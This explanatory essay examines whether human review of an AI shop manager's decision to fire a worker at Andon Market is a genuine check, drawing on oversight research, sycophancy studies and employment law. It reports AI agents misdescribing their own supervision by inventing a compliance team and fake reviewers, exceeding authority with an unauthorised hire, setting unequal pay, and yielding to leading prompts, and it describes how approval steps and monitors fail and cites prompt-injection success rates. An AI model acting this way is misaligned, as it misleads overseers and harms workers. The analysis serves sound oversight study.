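# Human review of an AI manager's decisions: is it a real check when a human manager would have decided the same?

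## What does it mean to review an AI's decision before it takes effect?

Advance review means that a person examines an AI system's decision before it takes effect and has the power to stop it. Companies use it when they let software act alone for most purposes but want a person to answer for the most serious acts, such as making a large payment, deleting data or dismissing an employee. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that in August 2026 the AI system that manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, recommended dismissing a worker, and that people at the company behind the shop reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. It is hardest to tell whether such a review protects anyone when a human manager would probably have made the same decision.

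### How software comes to manage people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as email, payments and schedules. It is built around a language model, the kind of system that also powers chatbots. A surrounding program gives the model its messages and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model calls, and returns the result for the next step. The model's output can therefore place an order or move a shift. The agent can act only through the accounts and tools somebody gave it, and through people who do what it asks.

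At Andon Market, an AI agent named Luna does a manager's job. Andon Labs, an AI research startup, rented the premises for three years and gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access to turn them into a profitable shop. Luna posted the job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, as The Next Web reported. It also wrote the employee handbook, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Andon Labs remains the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay. The model that runs Luna can change while the job stays the same. By December 2026 Luna ran on Claude Fable 5.2, made by the AI developer Anthropic, as a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows.

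### From proposal to action

An advance review begins with a proposal. The agent may write one out, or it may try to act and have the software intercept the attempt. A designer can also force the agent to propose an action by withholding the tool it would need to carry it out. In the trial described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of small shops in Anthropic's offices. Claudius could browse the web to compare suppliers but had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

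Next, a rule sorts the proposals into those that go ahead and those that wait. The rule may be a list of actions, a spending limit, a second AI system that grades each step, or just the agent's own sense of when to ask. The last is the weakest, since the agent then decides whether anyone reviews its proposals. For example, in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, an April 2026 post written in Luna's voice, the agent takes broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties" to "the Board" and settles most other matters alone.

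A reviewer can check much more with the full record than with a summary. Suppose an agent proposes to dismiss someone for lateness. A summary might give the number of late shifts, the rule and the recommendation. The reviewer can then check whether the conclusion follows from the facts, but not whether the facts are right or whether the agent left one out. To check that, the reviewer needs the shift log, the handbook, the warnings and the worker's own messages, and enough time to read them.

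The reviewer approves, changes or refuses the AI's decision, and a change or a refusal is called an override. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a refusal from that year. A customer pretending to have a budget of $1 million asked one of the company's vending-machine agents to source new language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote a message to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposing a licensing deal. The message failed human review and was never sent. An approval is harder to interpret than a refusal, because it looks the same in the log whether the reviewer examined the decision carefully or rubber-stamped it, which means approving it without an examination that could have led to a refusal.

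The last step is carrying out the decision. For a payment, the software releases the blocked payment. A dismissal usually takes a person. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) reports that at Andon Market, Luna itself recommended a conversation, so a human held it. Whoever holds that conversation has one more chance to hear something that is missing from the file, but this helps the worker only if that person has the authority to stop the dismissal.

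### Which decisions wait for a person

Nobody can review everything an agent does, so companies try to pick out high-severity decisions, those whose harm would be large or hard to undo. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), for example, describes how Anthropic used a model to grade past sessions of its coding agent for harm from 0 to 10. A 0 was a fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separated harm the user had ordered from harm the agent had caused on its own.

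Size and reversibility help a company decide which decisions to review before they take effect, but a small, reversible act can still be illegal. During Project Vend, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The draft covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in all. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Claudius also began negotiating to hire a staff member as a security officer at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. A spending limit would have allowed both, so a company has to consider legal risk separately from the amount of money involved.

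Who bears the harm also matters. The most serious harm on Anthropic's scale is damage to a company, as one would expect in a tool for programmers, and the check protects the company that installs it. A dismissal mainly harms the worker instead. A shop that dismisses an unreliable assistant loses little because it can hire another, but the assistant may be unable to pay the rent. An employer that graded decisions by its own losses would put most dismissals near the bottom of the scale and never review them.

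Sorting decisions by seriousness is also difficult because serious decisions grow out of minor ones. Luna's post mentions changes to employee schedules that no human approved first. One changed shift is trivial by almost any measure, but managers also use rotas, warnings and notes on lateness to build a case for dismissal. If the agent produced these records without review, the person who eventually reviews its recommendation is reading a file that the agent compiled.

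### Control, oversight and appeal

"Human oversight" can mean live monitoring, advance review or appeal, which protect people at different moments. In live monitoring, someone watches the agent work and may step in, but the agent does not wait for them. In advance review, the agent must wait for someone to review its decision before the decision takes effect. An appeal starts after the decision has taken effect, which for a dismissed worker can mean after the wages have stopped. The phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish clearly between these. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of American bills on the subject, found it unclear whether the phrase means that a human decides from the start or only takes part in an appeal.

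*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control is operational and acts before or during an event to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid the next one. By these definitions, an appeal to a human is remedial oversight, while advance review is a form of control, even though it is usually called oversight. A company should therefore judge advance review by the bad decisions it prevents. Good logs and a fair appeals process are worth having, but they are not evidence that the review prevents any bad decisions.

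Whether a reviewer is outside the system or part of it depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a human quality inspector on an automated production line. A manager can describe the inspector as an outside overseer of the line, or as one component of a larger system that makes and checks goods. For the dismissal of a worker, the second description seems better. Under it, a careless approval is a failure of the whole arrangement, while the first makes it easier for the company to blame the agent for the proposal and the reviewer for signing it. Manheim and Homewood also warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined computational decision may supply only "a veneer of human oversight". They think good designs are possible, but want the company to make a substantive argument that its own design works.

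### What companies review, and what they let through

Andon Labs itself has relied mainly on monitoring. In August 2025 the company had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology firms, and the agents running them made all the business decisions, including what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Staff read almost every customer conversation, which was possible only because the network was small. AI overseers read the agents' other output as it appeared, in short overlapping windows of messages, and reported obvious misconduct. From time to time a reasoning model reviewed longer stretches of the exported history. Andon Labs acknowledged that the live overseers often had too little context to tell whether an agent was telling the truth. The blocked email to MIT shows that the company held some outgoing messages for a person to review, but most of these checks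 catch problems only as they happen or afterwards.

At Andon Market, the range of unreviewed decisions grew. Luna's post lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and the schedule changes, all made without prior human approval. Asked whether it could fire employees, Luna answered "technically yes" and said it would not do so lightly. That answer deserves some caution, because agents' accounts of their own supervision are unreliable. When a member of Andon Labs asked a vending agent in 2025 who made sure that prices were fair, the agent described a pricing team with a compliance officer, in which at least two people reviewed every price change. No such team existed, and when asked for names, the agent made up four. Another agent claimed to use a purchasing tool that paused for a human click before each order, but that tool did not exist either. A company's records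 of which decisions its staff stopped are better evidence than an agent's description of the review procedure.

Project Vend adds a case in which the reviewer was itself an AI. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, Claudius handed out discount codes and gave away goods, including a tungsten cube. In the second, the company added a "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash, which announced that all financial decisions required its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed this in part to blind spots the two agents shared because they ran on the same underlying model. This was a small, informal trial of two programs, and human reviewers may differ, but it illustrates how a reviewer can be inclined to make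 the same mistakes as the agent whose decisions it reviews.

People did more in Project Vend than approve purchases. They also stocked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. The onion contract and the illegal wage offer both fell through because colleagues who saw the exchanges spoke up. Their intervention didn't depend on a formal review step, so both might have gone through in a shop with fewer curious onlookers.

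Coding agents have the most explicit confirmation rules, and those rules changed in 2026. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or modified a file. This led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users accepted 97% of these prompts, though they rejected 39% of the broader plans the agent proposed. From August 14, 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The check is a classifier, a model that sorts actions into permitted and blocked, and it targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row,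 or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside party; a user who wants them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar choice between "Auto-review" and "Full Access" modes. The testing firm Trajectory Labs compared them for Anthropic in July 2026, using malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts under Auto-review and 19.03% under Full Access. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

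These arrangements have people review a few exceptional actions instead of routine ones. That is sensible for shell commands but works less well for management. An email telling someone not to come in on Monday is technically trivial, but it is serious for the person who receives it. A classifier designed to protect code and data may not hold that email for review, so the employer has to write an explicit rule for it.

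### The promise and its limit

Andon Labs did make a rule of this kind, although its profile on the site of the startup investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, gives its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and says that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson described the shops in June 2026 as having no human decision-makers. But when the shop launched, the company had promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "For now." This requires a human to take part but doesn't specify what that human must examine, so the company could keep its promise by having someone approve every decision without examining it.

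Some bad decisions hardly need a formal reviewer because anyone who has worked in the field can see what is wrong with them. *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026) describes an agent called Mona that handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee at a café Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café's kitchen, which has no stove. It then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

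A recommendation to dismiss a worker who keeps arriving late looks ordinary because managers make such decisions every week, and a reviewer may agree with it before reading to the end. Yet it can rest on a faulty shift log, or on a rule that the manager enforced against one employee and waived for another, and still look just as ordinary. Reviewers who would have made the same decision themselves may see no reason to stop and check for these faults.

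## What happened when an AI store manager decided to fire a worker?

On August 14, 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee of Andon Market who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. TIME covered the story the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). Andon Labs said that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had fired a human before. But the conversation logs it published show that people played a large part in the dismissal. Company staff raised the matter, told Luna about earlier warnings, asked whether the worker was still right for the job, approved Luna's decision and carried it out.

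### The shop and its attendance rule

Andon Market opened on April 1, 2026, on a lease that cost $7,500 a month, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* Three years of rent at that price come to $270,000, so the shop could not last on its $100,000 budget without selling enough books, candles and prints, and it didn't sell enough. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* puts the balance at $61,200 and reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson blamed the losses on Luna's leniency and poor business sense. Four months of rent would explain $30,000 of the roughly $39,000 lost, if Luna paid it out of the budget. The Hustle's figure, "down $62k", looks like the remaining balance mistaken for the loss.

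Only Andon Labs, as the legal employer, could end the worker's contract, but Luna wrote the employee handbook. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. Luna finished the handbook six days before it hired the worker, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarized an August 2026 article in The Decoder. In its April post, Luna had promised to work with an employee first if performance became an issue.

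Then the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as Andon Labs put it. A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next by itself. The program around it stores notes and old messages and loads some of them into the model's input. If the program doesn't load a stored rule, the model answers as though the rule did not exist. Luna later found the handbook when staff told it to search, so the text had evidently survived in storage.

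### Seventeen late arrivals

On one shift when nobody else was on duty, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the worker's 17 late arrivals and let the rest pass without comment. The Hustle reports that Luna answered "no worries" to staff who were late and granted days off even when this meant closing the shop.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other complaints about the worker. The worker asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed but then withdrew permission. The worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker announced a second trip to the store, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

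Nearly all of this account comes from Andon Labs, which published the logs and has an interest in how the story is told. One of the few other witnesses, a part-time employee who had worked at the shop from the start, confirmed the firing to Pirate Wires, called the former colleague unreliable, and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity" of a supervisor. That supports the claim of unreliability, but it doesn't establish how many shifts the worker didn't start on time or what anyone had said about it.

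### From a warning to a dismissal

The dismissal began when a member of staff at Andon Labs messaged Luna, telling it to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines. According to TechFeed, the request also covered the grounds for dismissal, which would mean that staff had raised dismissal before Luna had proposed anything. Luna found the handbook and recommended a warning.

In a second intervention, Corbeels (2026) reports in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, a human manager described earlier offline conversations about the worker's performance and asked Luna to assess the worker's fit. The Star quotes the manager as asking Luna to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit." According to TechFeed, the earlier conversations had included a written warning. Luna then reviewed the worker's full history, listed the lateness, the card purchase, the ignored instructions and the general unreliability,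 and recommended "parting ways".

Luna also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. Most of the coverage omits this, but it means the reviewers chose dismissal over an option that would have kept the worker in the job for at least another two weeks. Luna planned how to tell the worker and the rest of the staff, and a human held the conversation.

Luna was still the manager when KQED published a podcast about the shop on December 2, 2026. The producer interviewed both Luna and the human employees about the aftermath.

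### Where the accounts conflict

The most important disagreement is about warnings. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, writes that Luna gave "progressive and repeated warnings" and extra training for months, without taking any contractual action. The Next Web and Ynetnews give similar accounts. But according to TechFeed, an earlier Andon Labs post reported that Luna and Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, had between them responded to 27 unexcused late arrivals without giving a warning, and had approved all 26 requests for leave.

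These accounts are compatible if Luna sent friendly reminders, which some reporters called warnings, and Andon Labs' staff held the formal conversations in person. Corbeels mentions offline talks, which fits this reading. If it is right, Luna may have had no evidence except the staff's account for the fact that changed its recommendation.

Under the handbook, the first penalty was a written warning and the second could be dismissal. The dismissal followed this policy if the worker had received a written warning and the lateness continued. If the worker had never received one, the company skipped a step in its own policy, and Luna's first recommendation was correct. A dated copy of the warning would settle the question, so a reviewer should have asked to see it before approving anything.

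The accounts also differ slightly on that first recommendation, though all describe something far milder than dismissal. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Corbeels and Ynetnews call it a formal warning, while TechFeed describes only a verbal caution.

Reports also differ on which model Luna was using. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. Both could be right for different months, since Andon Labs has changed Luna's model at least once, and one model may have written the handbook while another recommended the dismissal. Anyone who wants to repeat the decision needs to know which model recommended it.

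### Petersson's rule, and how the staff applied it

Petersson told Business Insider that Andon Labs would intervene if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. According to the explanation Pandey quotes, the company saw no need to intervene in this case "because the firing was warranted", given the clearly stated policy.

The rule sets a low bar for approval because it allows any decision that is lawful and not unethical, including a poor one. Petersson's reason also addresses only whether the worker's conduct warranted firing. Whether the firing was legal and ethical, as the rule requires, also depends on how others were treated, what the worker was told and whether the stated reason was the real one. Someone who arrives late for 17 shifts may well deserve to be dismissed, but a company could still dismiss that person illegally, for instance by using the lateness as a pretext.

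The staff intervened much more than the rule suggests. According to Ynetnews, Petersson said the company's oversight was designed to let the system show what it could do, without steering its decisions in real time. But the staff intervened twice over the failure to enforce an attendance policy, which is neither illegal nor, in any ordinary sense, unethical.

Andon Labs staff intervened again when Luna looked for a replacement. Luna recommended an applicant who had missed the first scheduled interview, and it treated a history of frequent job changes as broad experience. After staff reminded it of the dismissed worker's conduct, Luna decided to check references. It could not reach any of the people listed, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring them. Andon Labs then required at least one completed reference check. Luna could not meet the condition,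 so the applicant did not get the job. Staff overrode Luna on business grounds, probably sensibly, which shows that they were willing to block a decision they merely thought unwise. They therefore most likely approved the dismissal because they agreed with it. Petersson's remark that a human boss would have acted much sooner also supports this reading.

### Two decisions that the rule should have caught

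Luna also made at least two decisions of questionable legality. TechFeed reports that it approved shifts on seven days a week, which may have breached California labor law, and mentions this alongside Andon Labs' published figures on leave and lateness. California entitles employees to one day's rest in seven, with an exception for short hours. In *Mendoza v. Nordstrom* (2017), the state's supreme court held that an employer must tell workers about this right and stay neutral, but that workers may then choose to give it up. Employers usually owe extra pay for the seventh consecutive day in a workweek. The rota shows the hours, but to review such a schedule properly, someone also has to know the rate of pay and what the worker understood when agreeing to it.

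The other decision was about pay. SUCCESS reports that Luna set the hourly rate $2 lower for the women it hired than for the man. California law requires equal pay for substantially similar work unless a legitimate factor, such as seniority or experience, explains the difference. Such a factor may have existed here, but an employer would have to show it. The gap became public less than three weeks after the shop opened, but Luna had already set the rates. Barmann's article links to an earlier report, also on SFist, dated April 21, 2026, with a headline about the AI manager paying female employees less.

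Both decisions looked ordinary. A job offer at a normal shop wage looks suspicious only when somebody compares it with another offer, and a manager who gives a willing employee extra shifts seems generous. Andon Labs could intervene in an illegal decision only if somebody recognized that it was illegal. A review reserved for dismissals would have caught neither decision, because one was made at hiring and the other during routine scheduling.

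### Who decided?

Corbeels argues that humans steered the dismissal and an AI system contributed to it, and Barmann had the impression that the people behind the project led Luna to the decision. The order of events supports them. Luna had the handbook when it responded to the first message, and it recommended a warning. It recommended dismissal after the second message, so that message most likely caused the change.

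However, that message combined a fact with a leading question. The fact was that the worker had already had formal conversations and a written warning. This was decisive under the handbook, and any competent manager would want to know it. The question was whether the worker was "really the right fit", and a boss who asks a subordinate that has usually already decided. Because the two came together, a single run can't separate their effects. Andon Labs could replay the case with only the fact, and then with only the question. If Luna recommended dismissal on the fact alone, the staff had corrected a gap in its information. If the question alone was enough, Luna had repeated the staff's opinion and listed reasons for it.

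The difference matters because a company will want to count the AI's recommendation as evidence. Suppose an unprompted agent recommends dismissal in 80% of the cases that deserve it and 20% of those that don't. Its recommendation is four times as likely in a deserving case, so a reviewer who started out undecided should be 80% confident that the worker deserves dismissal. If a leading question raises the two rates to 95% and 70%, the recommendation is only about 1.4 times as likely in a deserving case, and the same reviewer should be only about 58% confident. These numbers are invented, but in general a reviewer learns less from an agent's answer when it depends more on what the reviewer wants.

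### How easily models change their answers

Several researchers have measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three models of the time questions in mathematics and medicine and then contradicted their answers. The rebuttals argued for the right answer when the model had been wrong and for a wrong answer when it had been right. The models changed their answers to agree with the rebuttal in 58% of cases, moving from wrong to right in about 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15%. Once a model had agreed with a rebuttal, it usually kept agreeing with further ones.

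Most of those changes were improvements, so changing an answer under pressure doesn't prove that the new answer is bad. But the researchers could look up the correct answers to these questions. Whether somebody is the right fit for a shop has no answer to look up, and a model has less basis for resisting a user who favors one conclusion. Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to this kind of judgment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which examined how models respond when people describe their own conduct. The 11 models they tested endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, including in cases that involved deception or manipulation. An employer who describes a troublesome employee to a model is also giving one side of a story.

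Andon Labs' own tests from 2026 are the closest to this case. The company replayed the choice of a replacement worker 21 times across several models, and the models recommended hiring the applicant every time. After staff reminded them of how the dismissed worker had behaved, the models changed their advice in 18 of the 21 runs and recommended checking references first. The reminder contained nothing new about the applicant and only indicated what the staff were worried about. Most managers would agree that the new advice was better, but the models would probably have responded just as readily to a bad hint.

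This compliance has limits. In 17 of the 21 replays, the models still recommended hiring the applicant after the trial shift, even though nobody had reached a reference. When Andon Labs tested the dismissal decision on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, it chose to dismiss the worker in only 20% of runs. A tendency to please can also help the worker if it extends to everyone in the conversation. The staff's messages probably influenced Luna a good deal, but it would be too strong to say they dictated the result.

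### The cat's paw

American employment law has dealt with a similar problem among humans for decades. In a "cat's paw" case, a biased supervisor gets an unbiased superior to punish an employee, and the employer then points out that the superior was unbiased. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paw, and the monkey gets the chestnuts.

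The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented the time he spent on reserve duty. One gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule about staying in the work area. The other later reported that he had violated its terms. The hospital's vice president of human resources, who did not share their hostility, relied on the report, looked through Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that the first supervisor had invented the basis for the warning, but the vice president stood by the dismissal without asking that supervisor about it.

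The court ruled for Staub, holding that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of unlawful hostility, intends the act to lead to a penalty such as dismissal, and the act is a proximate cause of that penalty, meaning a cause that is not too remote. It rejected the hospital's proposed rule that a decision-maker's independent investigation always breaks the causal link. An investigation protects the employer if it leads to the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act, but not if the investigator takes the biased report into account without determining that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it. The file the vice president had read contained the disputed warning.

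*Staub* interpreted a statute that protects members of the armed forces, and courts have applied its reasoning to other kinds of employment discrimination. The ruling does not make the dismissal at Andon Market illegal. No report suggests an unlawful motive, and California employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. But the case provides a good test of independence, which can show either that a reviewer is independent or that they are not.

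If Luna had recorded late arrivals by women and ignored the same lateness by men, a reviewer who read only its log would find every entry accurate and would approve a discriminatory dismissal. To correct for this bias, the reviewer would have to check other evidence, such as camera footage or till records for the whole staff, and establish that the dismissal was justified without relying on Luna's selection of facts. In the real case, Luna had formally recorded six of the worker's 17 late arrivals, so its log was a poor guide to the worker's attendance even without any bias.

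Whether a court would apply *Staub* to such a case is uncertain, because the doctrine depends on a supervisor's hostile motive, and it's unclear whether software can have one in the legal sense. A worker might have more success with a disparate impact claim, which concerns a practice's unequal effects and requires no proof of intent. *From Hire to Fire*, an article on the University of Miami Business Law Review's website, explains that a court has let such a claim proceed against the hiring-software company Workday. It also warns that firing people by AI can lead to wrongful termination claims.

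A person can also bias the AI. Suppose a manager wants to get rid of a worker for an illegal reason, such as pregnancy. The manager tells the agent about every late arrival, leaves out the doctor's appointments that explain them, and asks whether this employee is really the right fit. The agent writes a calm, well-organized memo that never mentions pregnancy, and a second manager approves it. The cat's paw doctrine fits this case much more easily, because the hostile motive belongs to a human supervisor and only reached the final decision through the software. The second manager's good faith would not protect the company unless that manager had investigated separately. If the first manager also signs the approval, the doctrine isn't needed, because the biased person made the decision.

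Andon Labs' role was closer to this second pattern, without the illegal motive. Its staff supplied the decisive fact, asked the question, chose between the two options that Luna offered and dismissed the worker. They knew things from the offline conversations that Luna didn't, so they depended less on the agent's file than the vice president did on Staub's file. But they could not independently check a recommendation they had helped to produce.

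### Should a responsible employer steer?

An employer can reasonably answer that it had a duty to steer. Luna had lost its own handbook and was missing information about a written warning, so its first recommendation was based on an incomplete record. Leaving that recommendation uncorrected to keep the experiment purer would have been unfair to colleagues and customers who found the shop closed. Human resources departments routinely steer human managers in the same way. They remind a supervisor of the policy, ask whether earlier warnings are on file, and question whether a lenient response is fair to everyone who arrives on time. Andon Labs was also open about its steering. It published the exchanges and wrote that Luna had "needed a nudge from us".

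This is a good defense of the intervention, but it also means that the company made the decision, with Luna as an adviser. In that case, the company was approving its own decision when its staff signed off. An HR officer who has urged a supervisor to dismiss someone should not later review whether the dismissal was right, even if the supervisor is an AI.

Andon Labs had another reason to bring in somebody else: it stood to benefit from the firing. The company studies what AI agents do when they run businesses, and it wrote that it had not been sure current models would decide to fire a worker. A first dismissal by an AI was therefore a research result. Barmann described the shop as a marketing tool, which suggests that the dismissal was also good publicity. A warning and a two-week improvement plan would not have made headlines around the world. The people choosing between the two options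 worked for Andon Labs, though there is no evidence that these benefits influenced anyone.

An employer can correct its agent and still get an independent review if different people do the two jobs. The person correcting the agent should give it only facts and documents, such as the dated warning, and avoid leading questions. The reviewer should not have written to the agent about the case. Before deciding, the reviewer should read the other person's messages and the agent's first recommendation, check the attendance figures against a record the agent did not compile, and talk to the worker. A small company may have no suitable reviewer on staff, but it can hire an outside employment adviser for an afternoon.

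## What does it show when reviewers approve a decision they would have made themselves?

Petersson said of the worker dismissed from Andon Market that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier", according to The Star. That is probably true, since the worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, which most employers would consider reason enough. But this supports only the dismissal. It doesn't show that the review was a real check, because reviewers who would have approved anything would have approved a justified dismissal too.

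### What makes a review a check

A review is a check on an AI agent only if it would have stopped a bad decision, meaning one that nobody should have made on the facts they could have found at the time. For example, the records may have been wrong, the penalty may have been too harsh, colleagues may have done the same thing and kept their jobs, or the law may have forbidden the decision.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also defines effective human oversight by its results. A person's involvement must make outcomes noticeably better, by preventing or limiting harm and by making decisions fairer and more reliable. Taken literally, this is slightly too strict, because even an excellent reviewer would have no effect on outcomes in a year when the agent happened to make no bad decisions. A better test is what the reviewer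 would have done with a bad decision, though that is harder to observe.

If the shop's system had logged when employees signed in to the till instead of when they unlocked the door, some of the 17 arrivals it recorded as late might have been on time. A reviewer who compared the log with camera footage would probably have noticed the error, but one who read only Luna's recommendation would not. In the real case, no report suggests that anyone disputed the lateness, so both reviewers would have approved the dismissal. An outsider who knows only that Andon Labs approved it can't tell which kind of reviewer the company had.

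### Two hundred proposals

Signal detection theory offers a way to measure the difference. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s, partly to describe how well radar operators distinguished aircraft from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of bad decisions they block, and their false block rate is the share of sound decisions they block. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who blocks everything has a perfect catch rate but also stops every sound decision.

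Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals, of which 20 are bad. Reviewer A stops 16 of the 20 bad ones, a catch rate of 80%, and wrongly stops 9 of the 180 sound ones, a false block rate of 5%. Of the 175 proposals A approves, 4 (2.3%) are bad. Reviewer B approves everything, so 10% of the proposals B approves are bad.

The theory distinguishes between a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell bad proposals from sound ones) and their response bias (how readily they refuse proposals in general). The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false block rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For Reviewer A this gives 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. A reviewer who refused 25 proposals at random would refuse as many as A but have a sensitivity of zero, and on average 10% of the proposals they approved would still be bad. A company that reports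 only how often its reviewers override the agent therefore omits their sensitivity, which is more important.

Suppose an outsider doesn't know whether a company employs A or B, thinks the two equally likely, and sees the reviewer approve one plainly sound decision. B was certain to approve it and A had a 95% chance of doing so, so the probability that the reviewer is A falls from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or about 49%. If the case was so easy that A had only a 1% chance of wrongly refusing it, the probability falls to 49.7%.

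An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if it is much more likely under one than the other. Careful and careless reviewers both approve easy, sound decisions, so one such approval is almost no evidence of which kind a reviewer is. The little evidence it gives points towards carelessness, because a careful reviewer sometimes blocks a sound decision and a reviewer who approves everything never does. Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to be careful or to approve everything, and a careful reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of sound decisions and approves about 20% of bad ones. After 50 approvals of sound decisions in a row, the probability that the reviewer is careful falls from 50% to about 7%. A single approval of a bad decision lowers it from 50% to about 17%.

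A reviewer can also have a good record because the agent made good proposals. If only 2 of the 200 proposals were bad, 99% of Reviewer B's approvals would be sound, and the company might well give B the credit.

### What a reviewer needs

To calculate these rates, a company needs many decisions and has to know which were bad. A shop that dismisses one person a year will never have enough unless somebody adds seeded cases, decisions already known to be bad. The shop can still examine whether its reviewer is in a position to stop a bad decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for this, on the assumption that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

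The reviewer must have causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button or a comment box nobody reads, does not count. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This suggests that a reviewer who can't really refuse may also stop trying to understand the case.

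Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognize a risk and what would avert it. The knowledge may be social or legal as well as technical, and it need not be perfect. Self-control means the reviewer can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can destroy it, as can a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. Finally, the reviewer needs fitting intentions, which include wanting to reduce the risk and giving suitable weight to the interests of the people affected.

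Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On their account, a reviewer who couldn't have known that a shift log was wrong is not responsible for failing to stop the dismissal, even if they signed the approval. A company that wants to hold its reviewers responsible must first give them access to the facts.

A reviewer can lack the right intentions without meaning any harm. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who uses an AI system to select applicants and must also ensure that its selections are fair. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite applicants who look weaker. A shop manager who has spent weeks covering for a colleague who arrives late faces a similar conflict when deciding whether that colleague deserves to keep the job.

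Reporting rules can discourage refusals too. Reviewers who must write a report each time they override the system may let a doubtful decision through because they can't explain their doubt well. A company could remove this imbalance by asking for written reasons for approvals as well.

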